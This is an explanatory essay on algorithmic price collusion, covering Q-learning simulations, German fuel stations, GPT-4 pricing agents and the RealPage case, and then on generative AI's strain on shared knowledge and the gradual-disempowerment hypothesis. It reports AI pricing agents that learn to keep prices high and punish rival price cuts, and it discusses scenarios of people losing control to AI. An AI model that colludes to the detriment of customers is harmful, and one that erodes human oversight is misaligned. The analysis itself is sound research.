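Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each sells 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €500 a day. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and draws 3,000 litres a day away from the other, it earns €640 a day until the other matches the cut, after which both earn €400 a day. An owner who expects the other to take ten days to respond might cut the price, because the station would earn an extra €1,400 first. If the other responds within five minutes, the station gains only about 50 cents before both are €100 a day worse off than when they started, so both owners leave their prices alone, though they have never spoken.

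Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. The harm falls on drivers, as it did on the villagers downstream of the ten firms, so neither owner has a reason to want a rule against it.

Competition law in most countries forbids firms to agree on prices, but it does not forbid them to charge high prices or watch their competitors' prices. A cartel that uses software is still illegal. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to carry out the agreement. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without such an agreement, so authorities have none to find. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that authorities look for communication because they can seldom prove that collusion caused a high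 price, and because they cannot observe the pricing rule a manager has in mind.

Lenient law also carried little risk because people are bad at tacit collusion. In early laboratory experiments, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, though some later experiments found more of it. From 2015 the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke warned, with little evidence at the time, that software might be better at it than people.

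### Two programs learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms each let a program set their price using a simple method called Q-learning. The programs started with no information about the market and could not send each other messages.

Each program keeps a table of how much it expects to earn, now and later, from each price in each situation. A situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, and so 3,375 entries in the table. In each period the program looks up the current situation and picks the price with the highest value. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, very often at first and less and less as time goes on. It then receives its profit and updates the one entry it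 has just used:

```
new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]
```

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price chosen, π the profit received and *s′* the situation that follows. The last term is the value of the best price in that next situation. The learning rate α sets how far new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Calvano and colleagues mostly used 0.15 for α and 0.95 for δ. If an entry is 6.00, the profit is 0.32, and the best value in the next situation is 6.20, then the new entry is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03, a slightly higher estimate of that price's value.

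To judge the outcome, the researchers needed to know what competition and monopoly would look like in the same market. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm simply chose its best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per period. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 from each. The index Δ places the actual average profit, π̄, between these two levels:

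```
Δ = (π̄ − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)
```

A profit of 0.32 gives 0.097 / 0.114, or 85%. The programs earned roughly that much in the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. The figure stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. It was 64% with three firms and still 56% with four.

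To test why prices stayed high, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to undercut the other for a single period and let both carry on as they had learned to. Suppose both had settled on a price of 1.78, at which each firm earns 0.323. A cut to about 1.60 raises the undercutting firm's profit to 0.355 for one period and costs the other firm about 30% of its profit. In the next period, the other program cuts its own price by about 13%, to around 1.54. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. On average, the brief price war costs the firm that undercut 3% to 4% of its long-run profit, and undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

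When one program cut its price slightly, both then charged even less than that lower price. If prices were merely drifting back to their usual level, they would not have fallen further. The further drop looks like punishment, though the programs had only learned which prices were profitable.

### Collusion or clumsy learning?

Some economists suspect that programs like these charge high prices because they have not explored enough to discover that lower prices would be more profitable, in which case the price war might be incidental. Calvano and colleagues tried to rule this out by making punishment impossible. Programs with no memory of past prices made only modest extra profits, as did short-sighted ones, whose Δ fell to 16% when the researchers lowered δ to 0.35. In about half of the main runs, neither program could have done better against the other, and on average the programs gave up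 only 0.2% of what they could have earned. These results are good evidence that clumsy learning is not the whole explanation. The evidence is not quite complete, because profits rose slightly again when δ fell even lower, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a quirk of the learning.

Simulations with other designs have produced different results. In a different simulated market, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin found that high prices came mainly from poor exploration. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had programs also learn about prices they had not chosen, by calculating what those prices would have earned, and prices fell close to the competitive level. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai got high prices from programs that ignored their rivals altogether, because the programs' price experiments happened to be correlated. These studies therefore don't support the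 claim that learning software colludes in general. Customers pay the same whether a high price comes from punishment or from a mistake, but mistakes are more likely to disappear as firms buy better software.

The objection that the programs learn too slowly is harder to answer. In a typical setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. During that time a real firm would lose money on random prices, and a cleverer competitor could exploit it. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined the method in detail in 2022 and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

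Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train their software in simulations first. But when they gave each trained program a new opponent, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not completely. Δ also fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random, and undercutting was often profitable. Their experiment shows that programs can learn to collude without being told to, but not how often they would do so in a real market.

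### German petrol stations

Since 2013 German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database. The authorities were worried about tacit collusion and wanted to help drivers find the cheapest pump. The same database lets a pricing program see a rival's price cut almost at once, which gives the rival less reason to cut.

AI pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) were the first to study what happened next, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. There is no public record of which stations bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov, two of the team, describe the four signs they used: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals' prices, how it reacted to the oil price, and how it reacted to local weather. The team counted a station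 as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these fell within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

A well-run station might buy software early and earn more anyway. The researchers therefore used differences between brands, since a head office that helps all its stations adopt the software is not responding to conditions at any one station. They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor had no measurable gain. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if every station adopted, but did not rise if only some did. If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

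The timing also suggests learning. In an earlier version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. By then each station had become more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Margins eventually rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

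The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software from changes in how they set prices. This is an obvious weakness, because a new manager could also cause such changes. The estimates varied with the method. For markets where both stations adopted, the estimated increase was 28% in Assad's 2020 draft and 38% in the 2021 version. The direction stayed the same, however, and random mistakes about which stations had adopted would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

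A bigger gap is that nobody outside the trade knows which station used which program. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations bought their pricing software from a single company, a2i Systems. Two stations with the same supplier might charge similar prices even if neither program had learned to punish the other's price cuts.

A study of Swedish stations between 2021 and 2023 had better records of which software each station used and when. Only a handful used AI. Their margins were somewhat lower on average than before, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Because so few stations used AI, the study could not test what happens when every station in a market uses it, which is when margins rose in Germany. The results do show that installing the software does not always raise a station's margins.

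### Language models told to earn a profit

A language model can set prices without years of trial and error, because its developer has already trained it on a vast amount of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 periods, the model received recent prices and its own firm's sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The instructions made long-run profit its top priority. They did not mention cooperation or avoiding price wars, and did not reveal that the competitor was a computer.

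Prices settled above the competitive level within those 300 periods, and how far above depended on small differences in the wording of the instructions. When the instructions repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. When they instead included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, prices were clearly lower, though still above the competitive level. A manager could write either version without thinking of collusion.

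The researchers also examined the model's notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether these sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early points in the runs, replaced the model's plan with one of them and restarted from there. The model then set substantially higher prices, which shows that plans to avoid a price war can keep prices high. Since the notes rarely mention price wars, such plans probably explain only part of the result.

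This answers the objection that learning is too slow, but not the objection that a simulated market is too tidy. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related experiment in which firms run by language models sold several goods and divided the markets between them without exchanging messages.

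Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have begun to use generative AI in pricing, so more direct evidence from real markets may follow. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that firms that adopted AI pricing of any kind increased their markups faster than other firms. This evidence is indirect because successful firms may be quicker to buy AI, and because pricing software can raise markups without collusion.

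### Landlords with a common adviser

The best-known legal case involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that landlords who should have been competing gave it private data on their leases, and that its software used this data to advise them all.

Private data matters because collusion breaks down when sellers can cut prices secretly. A landlord may advertise a flat at $2,000 a month and quietly offer the first month free. Competitors who see only the advertisement do not know they have to respond, but a shared program that receives the real terms of each lease can detect the discount. The US Department of Justice (2025) also alleged that this pool of data kept other software makers out of the market, since they could not compete unless landlords gave them the same information.

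This effect may well have been intended. The Justice Department's complaint against RealPage quotes a landlord who liked the product because it used other subscribers' data to suggest rents, and who added, "That's classic price fixing." He wrote this before anyone sued, but it is only one landlord's remark, and RealPage denied wrongdoing.

How much renters lost is uncertain. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that the software cost them an average of $70 a month per flat where landlords used it, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, whose research the Council drew on, put the rent increase at about $25 a month.

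RealPage settled with the US Department of Justice in November 2025. It agreed to stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents (MLex, *RealPage settles with DOJ, agrees to stop sharing nonpublic pricing data*, 2025) and not to train its models on data from active leases. Some training data must be at least a year old, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned prices between users, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement included no fine and no finding of wrongdoing (Baker McKenzie, 2025). One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the deal gave "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing".

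That seems too harsh, because the settlement stops the exchange of private data. But landlords may still all use recommendations from the same model, based on public rents, much as banks may all rely on the same risk model.

A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). North Carolina's own case was still going on then (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). In October another judge gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). That total is less than a tenth of the Council's estimate for 2023 alone. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), acknowledged that the court had not decided who was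 right.

### Laws for shared and separate programs

Two states passed laws in 2025 that make such cases easier to bring. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids people to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or to pressure anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. It also lets plaintiffs start a lawsuit without alleging facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. New York's law covers only housing but goes further. Since December 2025, landlords there may not set rents with software that collects data from several landlords and recommends what to charge, even if the data is public. RealPage sued to block the New York law on free-speech grounds.

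Competing firms do not break federal law merely by using the same software supplier. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs had not claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. An agreement is even harder to find when two firms use separate programs that learn to keep prices high. California's definition also excludes these separate programs, because it covers only software that two or more people use.

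Some economists, including Harrington, therefore want the law to forbid certain pricing rules, such as one that punishes a rival's price cut in order to keep prices high. A court can read such a rule in ordinary code, but not in a language model, whose behaviour may depend on one sentence in its instructions. In 2026 Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but he was talking about how firms should supervise their software, and his remark does not make tacit collusion illegal.

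Online marketplaces could act without a new law. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest showed in simulations that a marketplace can weaken collusion by giving more prominence to sellers who cut their prices. A seller that undercuts the others then gains more before they match its price. This depends on the marketplace wanting lower prices, and one that takes a percentage of each sale may not.

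### Why one program looks innocent

Calvano and colleagues point out that courts can obtain pricing software and run it in a simulated market, which they could never do with managers. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could run this test even before a firm uses the program, and flag any program that responds to price cuts in a way that keeps prices high.

Testing a single program would miss much of the effect. If a competitor's price never changes, the program has no price cuts to punish and may simply learn to undercut. If the competitor does cut its price, the program responds with its own cut, as any competitive seller would. The harm appears only when the other seller expects that response and leaves its price alone, which a stand-in competitor would not do. The effect also depends heavily on the particular pair, as shown by the programs that lost most of their extra profit when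 they met new opponents. The German results are consistent with this, since margins rose only where every station had adopted the software.

Interacting programs, like banks, need to be checked as a whole system, as Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025). For pricing software, that means running competing firms' programs against each other with the settings and instructions the firms actually use. No firm can do this alone, because it does not have its rivals' programs, and sharing them could itself look like collusion. An authority could do it if it first found out which firms use which programs. Clark and Ershov propose that it start with a census of the software petrol stations use.

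## Generative AI, individual output and shared knowledge

Pricing software can help sellers at their customers' expense, but chatbots may harm the people who use them. A programmer who asks ChatGPT about a bug gets an answer in seconds, but she no longer posts the question on a public website where the next programmer could find it. If such tools help each user while damaging a resource all users rely on, the users are in the same position as the ten firms around the lake. Researchers have measured the benefits to individual users fairly well, but the damage to shared resources is harder to measure, and some of it is still only forecast.

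### AI in the natural sciences

The best-known evidence comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They collected 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, and trained a language model to tell from a title and abstract whether the research had used AI. The model's F1 score was 0.875 on a sample labelled by experts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses papers that used AI or wrongly flags others. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

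Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, then calculated how wide an area a random batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less area than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, as if many people were working on one popular problem without reading each other's work. The researchers think this happens because AI needs a lot of data, so scientists who use it move to subjects where data is plentiful.

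AI may not have caused all of the gains to individuals, since an ambitious scientist with a large grant might try it sooner and would have published more anyway. The gap between AI users and other scientists remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause.

The 4.63% narrowing is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a change in science over time, and AI papers are less than 1% of the total. Papers that use electron microscopes presumably also cover less ground than papers in general. To show that AI has narrowed science, we would need to know what the same scientists would have studied without it. Sorting errors also matter because AI papers are so rare. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary paper in 500, about 82,000 of the 310,957 flagged papers would be mistakes, though such mistakes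 would more likely hide a difference than create one. Most of the AI papers used older methods for finding patterns in data, and Hao and colleagues call their results for the years since 2023 preliminary.

### Papers written with a chatbot

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots directly in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. To learn what traces chatbots leave in text, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choice with that of the originals. They then looked for the same traces in later abstracts, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three archives up to June 2024. After an author's first abstract with such traces, output rose by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science), relative to similar authors whose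 abstracts had no such traces. The increase reached 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because chatbots save the most work for people who write in a second language.

The way the study dates adoption may inflate these figures. An author counts as a user only from a month in which they post a paper, and people tend to post papers when they are productive. Authors who heavily edit a chatbot's text also count as non-users. Kusumegi and colleagues mention both problems and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

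Their more worrying result is that papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they were written without a chatbot, but less likely if they were written with one. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) points out that reviewers used to treat good writing as a sign of careful work, and proposes that they should now mostly ignore it. Good prose was never a reliable sign, but it saved editors time. Each author gains by polishing a weak paper, but when enough authors do it, polish no longer helps anyone choose what to read. Of the losses in science that people blame on chatbots, this one has the best evidence.

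The evidence for a loss of variety is much weaker. Kusumegi and colleagues found that chatbot users were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and that they cited newer and slightly less famous work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel, though this depends on how scientists use it. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed. In computer science it had been shrinking steadily since well before ChatGPT. Biomedical papers seemed to grow more alike after 2022, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers filtered out standard passages about licences and authors' roles.

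This study could miss a modest narrowing, because it averages over all papers, whether or not their authors used a chatbot, and because its measure of difference is close to its maximum for almost any two papers. It is still the most direct test of whether science as a whole has narrowed, and it found little sign of it.

### Stories that resemble each other

In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser randomly assigned 293 people to write an eight-sentence story alone, with the option of one idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Random assignment avoids the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Readers who did not know which group a story came from rated stories by writers with access to five ideas as 8.1% more novel than those by people working alone, and the least creative writers gained most. But stories by writers who could get one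 AI idea were 10.7% more similar to each other than stories by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser called this a social dilemma because each writer does better with the tool while readers get less variety.

The writers could not give GPT-4 their own instructions, and a novelist who spends a week arguing with a chatbot might write something more original. Other experiments have had mixed results. Lennart Meincke and colleagues found that nine people who used ChatGPT to come up with a toy made from a brick and a fan had independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, however, gave more than 800 people a brainstorming task and found that showing people many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied, though no better.

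Newer models still had this problem in 2025. That year, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers compared it to either a river or a weaver. A writer who switches to another company's chatbot may get much the same idea, just as different models tend to make the same mistakes. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the experiment needs to be repeated with newer ones.

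### Questions that nobody posts any more

On the website Stack Overflow, programmers ask questions and volunteers answer them in public. AI companies have trained models on those answers. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity on the site fell by 25%, relative to comparison sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The comparison sites were similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Posts on Stack Overflow got about as many votes as before, and experienced users cut back as much as beginners, so ChatGPT was not just replacing bad questions.

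Programmers asked fewer than 4,000 questions on the site in December 2025, down from more than 200,000 a month at its peak in 2014. Several news outlets reported the decline, but the reports that *The Capability Transfer* (2026) lists all used the same public database, so they are not independent evidence.

ChatGPT may not be the only cause of the decline. The number of questions had been falling slowly for years before 2022, partly because the site already had answers to the common ones, and partly because moderators were quick to close questions as duplicates, which drove newcomers away. Some discussion had also moved to chat groups. These causes predate ChatGPT, so they do not easily explain a sudden drop relative to the comparison sites. Moderators also went on strike in June 2023, but the 25% fall had happened by then. AI's share of the later decline is harder to estimate, because no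 similar comparison covers the whole period.

Wikipedia's decline is smaller and less certain. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human visits had fallen roughly 8% in a year. The Foundation blamed chatbots, search engines that answer questions directly, and young people's preference for video. It noticed the fall only after it got better at detecting bots that pose as human readers. If undetected bots had also inflated the 2024 figures, the true fall was smaller. Bots that collect material for AI companies have also raised the Foundation's costs. They caused most of the 50% growth in the bandwidth it used for images and videos between January 2024 and early 2025.

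So far researchers have measured only the drop in questions and visits. The Foundation's fear that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteer editors and donors is a projection, and so is the idea that AI models will get worse as people write less for them to learn from. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that generative AI can change people's incentive to produce good data, but they present this as a subject for research and offer no estimate. Models can also learn from software manuals, running code and their own users' conversations. The knowledge may survive but move from a public website into the private records of a few companies, which would help their models but leave everyone else with less to read.

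### More work for reviewers

Somebody has to check what people produce with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The officer chose to measure output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. After ten months, the developers had nearly reached the target. Meanwhile, the number of requests per reviewer doubled, software took over much of the reviewing, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

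The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so the extra speed did not obviously damage the product. However, that share includes only mistakes that somebody notices quickly, and code that nobody has properly read may cause trouble years later. The target counted only merged requests, so it did not measure the added burden on reviewers.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. The newest tools, which write code largely on their own, brought the total increase in commits (saved changes to code) to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's account of the paper. App stores had moderately more new apps, but people did not use apps more overall.

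Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. If the two count equally to begin with, which is a simplification, output follows this formula:

```
output = (0.5 × AI⁻³ + 0.5 × human⁻³)^(−1/3)
```

With both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the AI effort raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI would raise it by only 26%, because the people who test and approve the software can do no more than before.

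A company pays both its developers and its reviewers, so it can slow the developers down if the reviewers are overwhelmed. Volunteers who maintain free software can't do the same with strangers who send them work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, used to offer rewards for reports of security flaws. More than 15% of reports once described a real flaw, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Many were AI-written nonsense that took minutes to produce and hours to check. He ended the rewards in January 2026. He does not object to AI as such, and in 2025 the project fixed dozens of bugs that a researcher had found with the help of AI.

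Scientific publishing has the same problem. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because chatbots had made them so easy to write. Some conferences are trying AI reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that, in a survey about one trial, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, though 49.4% thought the reviews missed points a person would have caught.

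Using one AI reviewer may help more than using several. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. An editor who replaces one of three human reviewers with an AI therefore gets a fresh opinion, but replacing all three leads to a good deal of repetition.

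### Fewer jobs for beginners

If firms let AI do the work that beginners used to learn from, they may also be using up a shared supply of skill. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering several million American workers. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more.

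The researchers call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, using firms with records back to 2018, and tried to allow for other explanations:

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 |
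| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 (borderline) |
| All three | −8.0 (could be chance) |

Controlling for education makes the biggest difference, but that difference is hard to interpret. Jobs for graduates may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI. However, chatbots are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

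*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that working from home is the better explanation. Beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home. The study used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When estimated separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When the two were estimated together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly faded. Firms that had actually offered remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer beginners.

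The two are hard to separate because they affect largely the same jobs. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and janitors near the bottom, so telling the two apart depends on the minority of occupations that rank high on only one. The studies also measured different outcomes. One measured the number of young people employed, and the other measured the junior share of new hires.

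The timing supports remote work as an explanation for how the decline began. The economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. But the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured was still widening in mid-2026, when remote work was no longer new. Remote work and AI may both have contributed. Deming argues in his newsletter, Forked Lightning (*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*), that remote work broke junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could take over.

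Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026 that stood out from earlier summers. The rate among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, a Greek press report on the study. This does not contradict the payroll records, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a study for the US Census Bureau, reports that graduates from the most AI-exposed subjects were five percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. But unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in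 exposed jobs, and EPI, in *Class of 2026*, takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause.

The shared loss would come later. Suppose that training a beginner costs a firm €15,000 more than her work brings in, and that she will then earn €30,000 in profit for whichever firm employs her. If there is a 60% chance that she will stay, the firm can expect €18,000 from her later work, so it hires her. If AI then takes over her routine tasks, her early work is worth less and the net cost of training her rises to €20,000. The firm stops hiring beginners, although training one would still produce a net gain of €10,000 across all firms. Each firm would prefer that its rivals do the training. Firms probably trained too few people even before AI, as Lambert and Schindler note, citing a field experiment by Amanda Pallais.

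Lambert and Schindler warn that a lasting fall in junior hiring would eventually leave too few experienced workers. This projection could be wrong. A shortage would make experienced staff more valuable and give firms more reason to train them, though only after several years. AI might also become able to do the senior jobs. Payroll records cannot yet show a shortage, because a beginner who was not hired in 2024 would have become a senior engineer only in the early 2030s.

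## Competition and the gradual loss of human influence

A firm that stops training beginners because AI does their work for less is only trying to save money. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that, through many decisions like this, people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over their part in each. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version. This loss would require neither a rebellion by machines nor a plot by their owners, so it would be an unintended effect on the largest scale. It is still a forecast, whereas the thinning of the ozone layer has been observed.

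### The argument

The argument comes down to five claims:

1. Governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need their labour, taxes, votes and attention.
2. AI that can do most human work will weaken that need.
3. Competition penalises companies and countries that keep people involved when their rivals do not.
4. When people lose influence in the economy, the state or culture, they also lose it in the other two.
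5. People may eventually be unable to reverse the loss.

Kulveit and colleagues think that people influence institutions more by being needed than by deliberate acts such as voting and boycotts. Someone can buy a coffee mainly because somebody needs her work and pays her for it. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Even dictators need people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders, a check that automated security forces would remove.

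Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but decide less and less. In the worse one, which they think could end in human extinction, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

Their example of how a loss of human influence spreads from one area to others is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Remedies can spread the problem too. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

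*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture and claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The experiments on social media feeds do not support a claim this strong, since they mostly found little or no effect on political attitudes.

### Who would have the money?

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40. AI then takes over all the work, and output triples to 300, all of which goes to the owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post, points out that the owners are still people. Unless AI systems can own property, people as a group receive everything the economy produces. A 20% tax on the owners' income would raise 60, as much as the workers used to earn.

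People could lose their jobs without becoming poor, but most of them would depend on whoever sets the tax. The post accepts that power could end up with a few owners, executives and officials, but argues that there is little reason to think they would lose it too, unless AI is misaligned and pursues goals of its own. This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole loses control, but people who own no shares could still lose their influence.

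Kulveit and colleagues expect owners to leave more and more decisions to AI systems that are too fast and complex to oversee. In an interview with Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud gave the historical example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. The example shows that an elite can lose its position without losing a war. However, the aristocrats lost theirs to other people rather than to machines, and many of them stayed rich.

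### States that live on oil

A government that no longer needed its people might not tax AI companies to support them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar revenue and has less reason to bargain with taxpayers. They give no data for the comparison.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, goes further and says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to believe of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens get free schooling and health care and many work for the state. Those two countries better illustrate how people can live fairly well with little say in government. Their rulers also still need the people's consent. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king promised well over $100 billion for housing, jobs and benefits.

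Political scientists have argued for decades over whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters were less democratic than their incomes would suggest. But many of them were undemocratic before anyone found oil, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some from 1800. They reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only from about 1980, because foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took over the oil fields in the 1970s. This fits the theory that oil harms democracy through government revenue, but Andersen and Ross chose the date after seeing the data.

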